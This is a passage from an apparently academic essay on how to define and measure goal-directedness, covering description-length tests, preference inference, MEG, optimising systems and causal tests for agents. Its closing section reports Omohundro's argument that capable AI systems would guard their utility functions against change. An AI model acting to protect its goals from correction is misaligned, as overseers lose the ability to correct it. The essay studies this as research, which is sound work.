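Very few lookup tables allow a saving like this. *Goals and short descriptions*, a forum post on goal-directedness, points out that most are incompressible. There are 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of 6,000 bits but fewer than 2⁵¹¹ programs of 510 bits or less, so programs that short can produce fewer than one table in 2⁵⁴⁸⁹. A short description doesn't make something an agent, though. Shah's agent that always takes the action starting with "A" follows a very short rule, but the rule isn't short because of a goal.

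The 0/1 utility fails the test because writing it down means writing down the whole policy. If a system's moves through the mazes had no pattern, the goal description would contain all 6,000 bits of the table, an instruction to award points for matching it, and a planner to collect the points. For any policy, the instruction and the planner only make the description longer. Kennaway complained that the labelling contributes nothing, and this test measures how many bits it adds.

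### What counts as an input-output rule

The maze example exaggerates the advantage of the goal description, because a table is a very inefficient way to write a rule. A program that takes in a maze and a position and returns a direction is also an input-output rule, and the shortest such program may well be the planner with the green square built in, which also takes about 510 bits. So if any program counts as a rule, the goal description can't be more than a few bits shorter than the shortest rule.

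We could leave the planner out of the count, since people already know how to plan. The maze-solver's goal then takes 10 bits to describe, against 510 for its rule. But the rock's goal also takes 10 bits, the same as its rule, so its two descriptions tie. In an online discussion of what makes something an agent, one participant raised this problem for planets. Modelling a planet as something that "should" follow the laws of motion adds almost nothing to the length of the model.

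Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a definition of goal-directed intelligence that deals with all three cases. Roughly, a system has at least g bits of it if, for some utility function and prior beliefs, every policy that does at least as well as the system's own takes at least g bits more to describe than the utility function and beliefs together. Leaving the beliefs aside, the maze-solver's utility function takes 10 bits and the shortest policy that does as well takes about 510, so g is about 500. For the rock, the utility function and the policy both take about 10 bits, so g is about zero. With the 0/1 utility, g is also about zero for any system, because the utility function already contains the system's own policy.

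This seems the best version of the test, but it is hard to apply because we would need to know that no shorter policy does as well. If a 60-bit rule, such as keeping a hand on the left wall, reached the green square just as quickly, the maze-solver's g for that goal would drop to 50.

### Why brevity can't pick out the goal

Unlike the maze-solver, which plans almost perfectly, people make planning mistakes. To infer what someone wants from what they do, we also need to know how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a preference for short descriptions could be used to infer both. They represent a person as a planner and a reward function. The planner, which includes all the person's biases, takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A pair fits the person if the planner, given that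 reward function, returns the policy the person follows.

Without any further constraint, every reward function fits every policy, because some planner turns the one into the other. The hope is that the true pair is shorter than the silly ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann found three silly pairs that are about as short as any pair can be:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for any other |
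| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for any other |
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | 0 for everything |

The proof has two steps. First, we can recover the policy from any pair that fits by running the planner on the reward function, which takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. Second, we can build each pair in the table from the policy with a few more lines of code, so each is within a small constant of the shortest possible length. For the maze-solver, the true pair takes 510 bits and each silly pair might take 530.

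Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could rig a programming language so that the true pair has the code "0" and everything else has an extremely long code. They assume a reasonable language, in which simple operations like taking a maximum or reversing a sign have short programs.

They also show that opposite reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, which make it unlikely that Bob has the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has persuaded her that he has them. The two reward functions are opposites, and both explain the call. More generally, if a planner and a reward function fit someone's behaviour, so do the opposite reward function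 and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The second description is longer by only a couple of sign changes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for people the sensible pair is longer than the silly ones. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, change how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of each such bias and define what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. In one experiment on Allais's problem, people gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that the sensible pair is longer is a conjecture, but the proof that the silly pairs are nearly as short as possible doesn't depend on it.

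Penalising computing time as well as description length doesn't rule out all the silly pairs. It counts against the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for each available action (four times in every cell of a maze) to find the one with the highest reward. But it doesn't count against the planner that ignores rewards, which runs the policy only once. Limiting only the length of the planner doesn't help either, because the greedy planner is very short, and limiting only the length of the reward function still allows a reward of zero.

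A forum reply objected that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which nobody believes. Physicists explain their observations by laws together with initial conditions, and they could just as well put everything into the "laws" and leave the initial conditions blank. The comparison seems right, but it may support Armstrong and Mindermann. Simplicity helps physicists predict what will happen, and it would help us predict what Alice will do. It doesn't follow that we can use simplicity to decide how to divide a short description into parts, which we must do to know what she wants.

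Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply. People must already share such assumptions, because they often agree about what other people want. Kosoy's definition also contains one, that a system has a goal only if it does well by that goal. This rules out the possibility that the maze-solver is trying to avoid the green square and failing every time.

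In the discussion about planets, another participant doubted that even a good method would find a definite preference in a rock. To interpret anything, we have to guess which parts of it stand for what, and then improve the guess. Many different starting guesses might lead to roughly the same answer for a person, but for a rock the starting guess determines the answer. Similarly, watching a planet's orbit can't rule out that the planet wants to be something it is unable to become.

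Someone else in the discussion made a similar argument about the length of descriptions. We can interpret the heat moving through a rock as any computation, but the key we need to do so keeps growing as the computation goes on, and all the information is in the key. Similarly, someone who reads an elaborate goal into a rock has to supply the goal.

### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues turned description lengths into probabilities. A description of ℓ bits gets a prior probability proportional to 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves it. They assign half the total probability to devices and half to agents, and then compare how well each half predicts what the system did:

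P(agent given behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agent descriptions, weighted by their priors, and M_d is the same average over the device descriptions.

They applied this informally to some familiar cases. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat's rule and goal are about equally simple to describe. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go at a high level just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. But that goal predicts perfect play, so a full description would also have to include the network's mistakes.

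Orseau and colleagues noticed the problem that a rule can contain a planner. If any program can be a device, one of them is an interpreter that runs any agent description, so the shortest device description is never longer than the shortest agent description by more than the length of the interpreter. They suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length. But if agents' planning time still isn't counted, the penalty on devices may be so large that everything looks like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting every bit of the goal as two. A 0/1 utility built on a 6,000-bit table would then add at least 12,000 bits to the agent description, making it much longer than the device description. The factor of two is hard to justify except by its results.

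The experiments avoided all this by allowing only a few descriptions. A yellow triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, with some rate of error. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. Six possible things in front and four possible last moves make 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules.

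The results, converted here into bits, measure how surprising the triangle's moves are under each kind of description. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
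| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The 10-bit difference for the magenta balloon makes an agent nearly a thousand times more probable than a device. The route to the blue balloon is very roundabout, but it still counts as an agent's, because a device that can detect only one cell ahead would rarely get there. For the random moves, neither description is shorter than a plain list, which takes exactly 200 bits.

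The triangle that changed goals looked like an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent description to include changes of goal in that case. With a single fixed goal, the agent description needed 133 bits, while the device description needed 93. The agent description of the wall-follower might also have been shorter if "avoid walls" had been on the list of goals.

So the 0/1 utility gets no credit in these experiments only because the experimenters left it off the list. They also let the agent descriptions use the triangle's position on the whole map, while the devices receive very little input. A device given its position could store the route to the magenta balloon, and the comparison might then be much closer.

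*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) raises a challenge for the whole approach. It allows an observer to attribute any beliefs to a system as well as any goal, where a goal is an event that the system tries to make happen at least once. The paper proves that every deterministic policy is the unique best one for some combination of beliefs and goal. For example, an observer could attribute to the thermostat the belief that departing from its policy even once would make success impossible from then on. This works in the same way as the 0/1 utility, except that the policy is written into the beliefs.

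In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that this calls into question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. But Orseau and colleagues need only some descriptions to be better than others, even if devices can do everything that agents can. McGregor and colleagues agree that explaining a real system by such a belief would rarely if ever be fruitful. Their framework can't rank attributions, and they suspect that the way to do so lies in the limits on what a system can compute or remember.

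Such limits change which behaviour is best. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he takes the first, and if he never exits, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him a one-in-four chance of taking the second. So a random policy can be better than every deterministic one for a system without a memory.

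### How well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) drop the comparison with devices. They measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing would, and call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To avoid assuming that the system is perfect, they consider every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice, this policy picks action a with probability

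P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. MEG uses whichever β predicts the system best. It is the average log-probability of the system's choices under that policy, minus what random guessing would score.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Cheese has utility 1 and no cheese −1. The best β is the natural logarithm of 2, which makes the predicted probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The mouse's score is

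0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues say one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. That choice would be a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

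If we don't know the goal, we can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row between the start and the goal. Wind sometimes blows the agent an extra square towards the cliff. The agent gains 10 points at the goal, and loses 10 on a cliff square and 1 on any other square. A small neural network represented the unknown utility function, which could depend only on the agent's position.

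In the first test, the agent acted at random some of the time. When 10 per cent of its moves were random, it scored 2.4 for the true goal and 26.1 for the best goal the search could find. At 50 per cent the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90 per cent both were below 0.1. A score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that usually does the right thing. One likely reason is that MEG compares the agent with a model that makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent was just as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else.

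They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal, using agents that acted optimally:

| Goal squares | Score for the true goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best goal stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal consisting of just those squares predicts its route better than the true goal does. In the first row, the search found a utility function that scored lower than the true goal, which can happen because the search doesn't always find the best one.

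The 0/1 utility doesn't raise a system's MEG score as long as utility can't depend on the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that if it can, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MEG therefore relies on the kind of restriction we considered for states and trajectories, and it has the same loophole, so a thermostat with a logbook can still get the maximum score. They mention that one could instead penalise complicated utility functions, which would mean counting bits again.

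MEG can also give a rock a high score. If a rock can't affect anything, it scores 0, as it should. But suppose we treat a rock on flat ground as able to stay still or roll in any of four directions, and we watch it stay in one place. A utility of 1 for being in that place predicts its behaviour perfectly, so the rock scores about as high as anything could. This happens because MEG compares the utility's predictions only with random guessing, and not with the 10-bit rule "stay put", which predicts the rock just as well.

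MEG also cannot separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect some end only through certain means, the system scores at least as high for the means as for the end. If the mouse can eat only by reaching the cheese, it scores at least as high for reaching the cheese as for eating.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that such problems are unavoidable. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The CliffWorld result partly supports them, since a narrower goal scored higher than the one the agent was built to pursue. But once we fix the options and the class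 of utility functions, there is still an objective fact about which of two stated goals better predicts the agent's route.

In one of their less troubling cases, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up there whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether MEG handles this case, because the answer depends on how we set up the model. If every route has the same utility, MEG uses only the random policy, and the mouse scores 0.

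They also object that these measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It scores a language model that moves through grids towards a goal, mainly by how often the model takes an optimal step. The model did worse in larger grids and among more obstacles, and its accuracy fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to 20 steps away. Presumably its goal was no weaker when it was further away. This test gives the 0/1 utility no credit, because the experimenters chose the goal in advance, but for the same reason the scores can't show whether the model had some other goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a possible remedy from Everitt and colleagues, who first test a system's capabilities and then compare its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow.

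All the experimental scores here depend on the situations in which the system was observed. For example, a mouse that always turns left will seem to want cheese as long as the cheese is on the left. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different parts of the world.

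## Telling agents from devices by how they respond to change

To distinguish a mouse that always turns left from one that looks for cheese, we can move the cheese. Several accounts of agency rely on real or imagined experiments like this, in which we change something about a system's surroundings and see whether its behaviour adapts.

Dennett uses such an experiment on the thermostat. He first says it has a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then takes most of this back, because an engineer could attach the same mechanism to other equipment to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It would work as before, so it is hard to see how its states could be about heat.

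Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and its internal state would change if someone moved it to new surroundings. Dennett thinks that a device with enough of these connections has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats. He sees the difference between the simple thermostat and us as very large but still one of degree, with "no magic moment" in between.

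*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* looks for behaviour that a goal explains and no single mechanism does. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and only these. But a single switch explains everything a thermostat does to keep a room warm. Dennett makes a related point about Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would still miss something if they didn't see that the broker could have ordered the same 500 shares with quite different finger movements, and that the market would have reacted the same way.

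*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives conditions under which a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and acting on them optimally, rather than comparing how well different descriptions predict its behaviour. Requiring the beliefs to change sensibly as evidence comes in does little to exclude silly attributions. McGregor and colleagues show that if some beliefs and a goal make a policy optimal, then after any observation an updated version of those beliefs makes the rest of the policy optimal too. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system also assumes it hasn't succeeded yet. This assumption does no harm because the goal is to succeed at least once, so if the system already has, nothing it does now matters. The proof assumes that the system has unlimited memory.

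So we can go on forever attributing to a thermostat the belief that one departure from its policy would ruin everything. To find out more, we have to change the world and not just the beliefs we attribute.

### Recovering from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still ends up at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Similarly, if someone knocks down a few walls of a half-built house overnight, the builders put them back the next day.

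Billiard balls bouncing around a table fail the test. We can call their final arrangement their target, but if we nudge one ball, they all come to rest somewhere else. The test therefore deals with a problem that *Defining optimization* compares to the trivial utility function, which is that one can always say a system was optimising for whatever happened.

A ball in a valley passes this test, because it rolls to the bottom from wherever we put it. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. The ball recovers from a push, but not from a barrier across its path. If we add a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. The robot also makes the target easier to change. Flipping one sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the top of the valley. Without the robot, no change that small would make the ball roll somewhere else.

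*A Matter of Time* (2026) warns against calling something an agent whenever an observer can find a state it seems to prefer. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all behave in stable or recurring ways, but for very different reasons. Flint avoids this mistake by counting a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent, so we need a further test to tell which optimising systems are agents.

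Some things that seem to optimise may also fail Flint's test. Wentworth's example was a program that uses algebra to find the lowest point of a curve in one step, so there is no intermediate guess to disturb. Flint replied that practical solvers nearly always work in steps. Another reader defended the definition by pointing to the place in memory where the program writes its answer, which ends up holding the right answer whatever number it held at first. Wentworth objected that every program with an output would then be an optimiser, and the reader largely agreed. So Flint's definition can become almost as permissive as the 0/1 utility if we can choose the starting points and targets freely.

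Agents that seek variety are another difficult case. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* describes agents that try to explore the widest range of actions and states they can. They can perform as well as agents that maximise reward, but they may not settle into a small set of states.

### The bottle cap and the liver

On a simpler definition, a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Filan gives two counterexamples in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. A bottle cap keeps far more water in a bottle than would stay there without it, but it is just a rigid object that someone designed for that purpose. Without a working liver, Filan would have much less money in the bank, but his liver is not optimising his bank balance.

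The bottle cap fails Flint's test because the water starts in the bottle and stays there. If a drop gets out, the cap does nothing to bring it back. Flint doesn't say whether the liver passes. He says a person earning money is part of an optimising system, but asking which organ does the optimising may be like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

To single out one part of a system, Shah suggested that an object solves a task if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimising system for that task. This works for the thermostat, since a room with a boiler won't stay near 68 degrees until a thermostat is installed. But it seems to bring back the problem of the liver, because a person without a liver can't earn a living until a surgeon provides one, so the liver would count as solving the task of earning a living.

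Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes cases where definitions fail in the other direction. They are based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's examples of people who couldn't have done otherwise. Suppose Alice plans a murder and carries it out, but if she had hesitated, someone else would have forced her to do it. The victim would have died either way, so Alice made no difference to the outcome, even though she was pursuing it.

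Filan thinks we should look at how a system works inside. A program that repeatedly adjusts its answer to raise a score is optimising, and we can see this from the code without running it. One reader replied that things look like agents only while we don't understand them. Bubbles in a pan of boiling water grow, move towards lower pressure, split and disappear, much as bacteria might, but nobody minds turning off the stove. But we fully understand some optimisation algorithms, and they still seem to be optimising. In a later review, Filan said he knew of no definition that does what he wanted.

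### Changing what actions lead to

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy when its actions had different effects. A rock might be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price.

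To turn this into a procedure, they use causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U):

D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

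Each variable also has a "mechanism", which is the rule that determines it. The mechanism for X is how the ice works, the mechanism for U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's own decision rule. An experimenter can change the first two:

| Chance of ending up where it meant to go | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Best choice |
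|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Right |

The mouse has to know about each change, so the experimenter keeps it in place for many trials and looks at what the mouse does once it has learned. The procedure then goes like this:

1. Change where the cheese tends to be and leave the ice alone. The mouse's rule changes, so we draw an arrow from the mechanism for U to the mechanism for D. Changing only the ice gives us a similar arrow from the mechanism for X.
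2. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, for example by handing it out by lottery. The mouse no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Nothing in the graph comes after the cheese, so the mouse must care about that for its own sake.
3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice, so that it slides left or right at random. Its rule stops responding to where the cheese is. This shows that it was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

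So D is a decision and U is the utility it serves. MEG, the previous section's measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour, couldn't separate ends from means in this way. Kenton and colleagues also point out that their test works even for a single choice between left and right, which is so simple that describing it in terms of a goal is no shorter.

The third step is needed because things that aren't agents can also respond to change. Suppose a wider pipe carries faster water, which wears the rock down. The rock's size then depends on the pipe's width. But the water would wear the rock down even if the rock's size made no difference to the flow, so the rock isn't adapting for the sake of any result.

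Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right graph if the agent always chooses optimally, makes the same choice whenever there is a tie, and can learn about every change, and if the experimenter can alter every mechanism at will. Real mice don't always choose optimally. The procedure can also wrongly count agents with the same goal as one agent, as it does when a person and a robot share one utility.

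The 0/1 utility does badly here. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. If we define a score as 1 when the mouse goes right and 0 when it goes left, "went right and scored 0" is a contradiction, so the score can't be a separate variable. We could get round this by building a lamp that lights up whenever a thermostat follows its policy. But if we then rewired the lamp to light up only when the thermostat departs from its policy, the thermostat would carry on as before, so the lamp isn't its goal. For the same reason, its goal isn't the logbook, which was a loophole in the tests that restrict what utility may depend on.

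### Comparing the tests on the same cases

The table applies these tests to six cases, with the mouse for comparison. Flint and Kenton et al. discuss some of the cases directly, and the verdicts on the others follow from their definitions.

| Case | Does the intentional stance help? | Flint's optimising system? | Compares or improves options inside? | Adapts its own policy? | Adapts if we include what made it? |
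|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on flat ground | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ball in a bowl | Barely | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | A little | Yes, with its room and boiler | No | No | Yes |
| Table of a planner's moves | Yes | Yes, in the mazes it covers | No | Depends on the table | Yes |
| Swimming bacterium | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Mostly no | Yes |
| Digger wasp, as in the story | Up to a point | Yes | No | No | Yes |
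| Mouse that learns | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Suppose someone makes a lookup table of every move that the maze-solver from the previous section would make in thirty mazes, and builds a device that reads its next move from the table. In those mazes, the device does what the maze-solver would do, so it still reaches the green square if we move it to another cell. But if we rewire its wheels so that "left" takes it right, it fails, whereas a maze-solver that noticed the change would compensate.

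A bigger table could pass even this test if it listed the planner's move for every history, including those in which the wheels are wired the wrong way round. With four possible observations at each step, there are over a trillion histories of twenty steps, so nobody is likely to write such a table by hand. But if a planner filled it in, the device would adapt exactly as the planner does without ever comparing two options. It would then count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, but not under a test of its internal workings. Which verdict is better depends on what we want to know. Treating the device as a planner would let us predict what it will do, but would mislead us about how it works.

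The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by random tumbles, and tumbles less often when it senses sugar getting more concentrated. This brings it to the sugar from many starting points. But it also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and presumably an individual bacterium wouldn't stop just because they did it no good. Its response to a new patch of sugar follows a fixed rule, like a thermostat's response to cold.

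Looking inside a system doesn't settle whether it is an agent. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that *E. coli* intuitively seems to do something agent-like, but that biologists' models of its chemistry are huge systems of equations that are hard to interpret. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses a broader notion of agency than the table and counts bacteria as goal-directed agents. It requires an agent to be able to choose between options, but allows the choice to be caused and even predictable.

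In the usual story about the digger wasp, she drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to look around. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to look again, every time. She does quite well by Flint's standard, since she keeps undoing the disturbance and would finish the job if the experimenter stopped. But she fails by Kenton and colleagues' standard, because she doesn't change her routine even though leaving the cricket outside now has a different result.

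Real wasps may be less rigid than the wasp in the story. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the observation to the naturalist Henri Fabre in 1879 and finds that the actual results don't match the story's clear message. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and people still cite it as evidence that insects behave rigidly. The table's result therefore applies only to the wasp in the story. To know whether living wasps pass, we would need to know how they behave after many trials, and whether they change because of the effects of their actions or just tire of the routine.

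### Whether the maker counts

The last two columns have different answers for the thermostat, the wasp and others because they use different boundaries for the system. Suppose the heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it. The thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known what the heater would do, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

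They say the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, it usually won't adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They admit that having to consider where a system came from may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. *Agency from a causal perspective* lists trained policies as agents without this qualification.

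A reader of *Discovering agents*, a forum post about the paper, thought "consequentialist" would be a better word than "agent", because most people already have their own idea of what an agent is. The suggestion has some merit, since the definition picks out things that act as they do because of the consequences. It can apply to a factory and its products taken together, which few people would call an agent.

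Including the maker also changes how we classify the bottle cap, because the company would make wider caps if bottles had wider necks. Suppose two identical rocks block two identical pipes. One washed in by chance, and a plumber picked the other because it fitted. If the pipes had been wider, only the plumber's rock would have been bigger. We couldn't tell which rock was which by examining them, so it would be odd to say that one of them has a goal, and more natural to say that the plumber had one.

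We also have to be careful about what a thing's origins explain. A reader suggested to Filan that the cap and the liver come from optimisers, and that we can recognise an optimiser's product because some quantity would be much lower without it. Filan replied that by this standard natural selection would be the product of something that wanted more Holiday Inns, since there would be none without natural selection. The reader then added that the optimiser has to exist before its product. Flint goes further in separating a system from its origins. Natural selection may explain how a tree came to exist, but it doesn't make that tree grow back after someone cuts it down.

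### Reference frames

Abel and colleagues hold that each of their four conditions for agency depends on a choice the observer makes, and they call a set of these choices a reference frame. One choice is where to draw the system's boundary, which could usually go in several reasonable places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of someone holding a stick. We might treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.

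Abel and colleagues appeal to Kenton and colleagues on the source of actions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables we include. For example, if we leave the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the mouse's position becomes the last thing its choice affects, and the procedure labels that position as its utility.

They point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees seems to have that goal. We need some principle to say why the goal is meaningless. Adaptation raises a similar problem. We could say that a thermostat adapts whenever it turns the heating on in response to cold, or that it never adapts because it always does the same thing in the same situation. Our verdict on the bacterium depends on which description we choose.

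Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They seem right that we have to make these choices, but once we have made them, whether a system has a goal can still be a matter of fact. Speed is also relative to a frame, yet a parked car's speed relative to the road is zero. Suppose we treat the rock in the pipe as a system on its own, and count something as its goal only if the rock would behave differently when its behaviour no longer led there. The rock then has no goals, whoever does the experiment. Assigning it the 0/1 utility doesn't alter this, because changing what earns a 1 makes no difference to what the rock does. Abel and colleagues allow for this when they say that an added principle can rule out some kinds of goal as uninteresting. Dennett likewise held that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well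 it works is perfectly objective.

Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is still disputed. Our purpose in asking often gives us a reason to prefer one frame. If a heater has just been installed backwards, its owner needs to know what this thermostat will do, and it won't help that the designers would have made a different one. But a forecast of what thermostats will be like in ten years should include the designers.

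Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes how scientists in different fields might see a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. If researchers block that route, it finds the next best one. A control theorist sees feedback loops, a developmental biologist sees goal-directed behaviour, a computer scientist sees an optimisation process without a true agent, and a cognitive scientist may see no agency at all. Hallgren thinks each description is useful for some purposes and none is simply wrong, but some of them lead to different predictions. On Hallgren's account, the cognitive scientist expects a mould that has solved one maze to be no better at the next, and the biologist expects it to adapt to new kinds of disturbance in ways that simple feedback wouldn't explain. Researchers can test both predictions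 without first agreeing on whether the mould is an agent.

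## Whether a system with weak goals has a reason to become more coherent

The learning mouse did well on nearly every test for agency, but its preferences could still be inconsistent. It might prefer cheese to grain, grain to seeds and seeds to cheese. Unlike the rock, such a mouse has something to lose. Does that give it a reason to make its preferences consistent, and would it have stronger goals if it did?

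### Omohundro's argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an influential argument that a capable enough system would make its own goals more coherent. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he predicted that advanced systems would try to behave like rational economic agents and to protect their utility functions from change. He explained the reasoning in a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

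A system that can rewrite its own software can affect everything it does from then on. If it makes itself faster, it will do better at its goal, but if it changes the goal by accident, it will do worse at the original one. So it has a reason to study itself and clarify its goal before it changes anything.

Suppose a system would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It could go round in circles for ever, using up time and fuel. Omohundro thinks that competitors and natural selection create pressure to remove only the mistakes that someone is currently exploiting. A system that examines its own design can also look for mistakes that nobody has exploited yet. It has an incentive to remove them all, if doing so doesn't take too many resources, and a system that removed them all would maximise expected utility.

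This argument assumes that the system already has a goal. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Neither the rock nor Shah's twitching robot is intelligent in this sense. *AI prediction case study 5* recounts Omohundro's example of a superintelligent chess computer, which starts with the goal of playing well and is led by that goal to replace it with a utility function.

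For a system with goals, the argument also doesn't establish which preferences to give up. Omohundro expects such a system to protect what it currently wants, so a machine that loves books would avoid any change that might make it burn them. But the traveller can't break out of its circle without giving up at least one of its three preferences. If preferring Memphis to New York gives it a reason to keep that preference, the other two preferences give it the same kind of reason to keep them.

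### Grace's force

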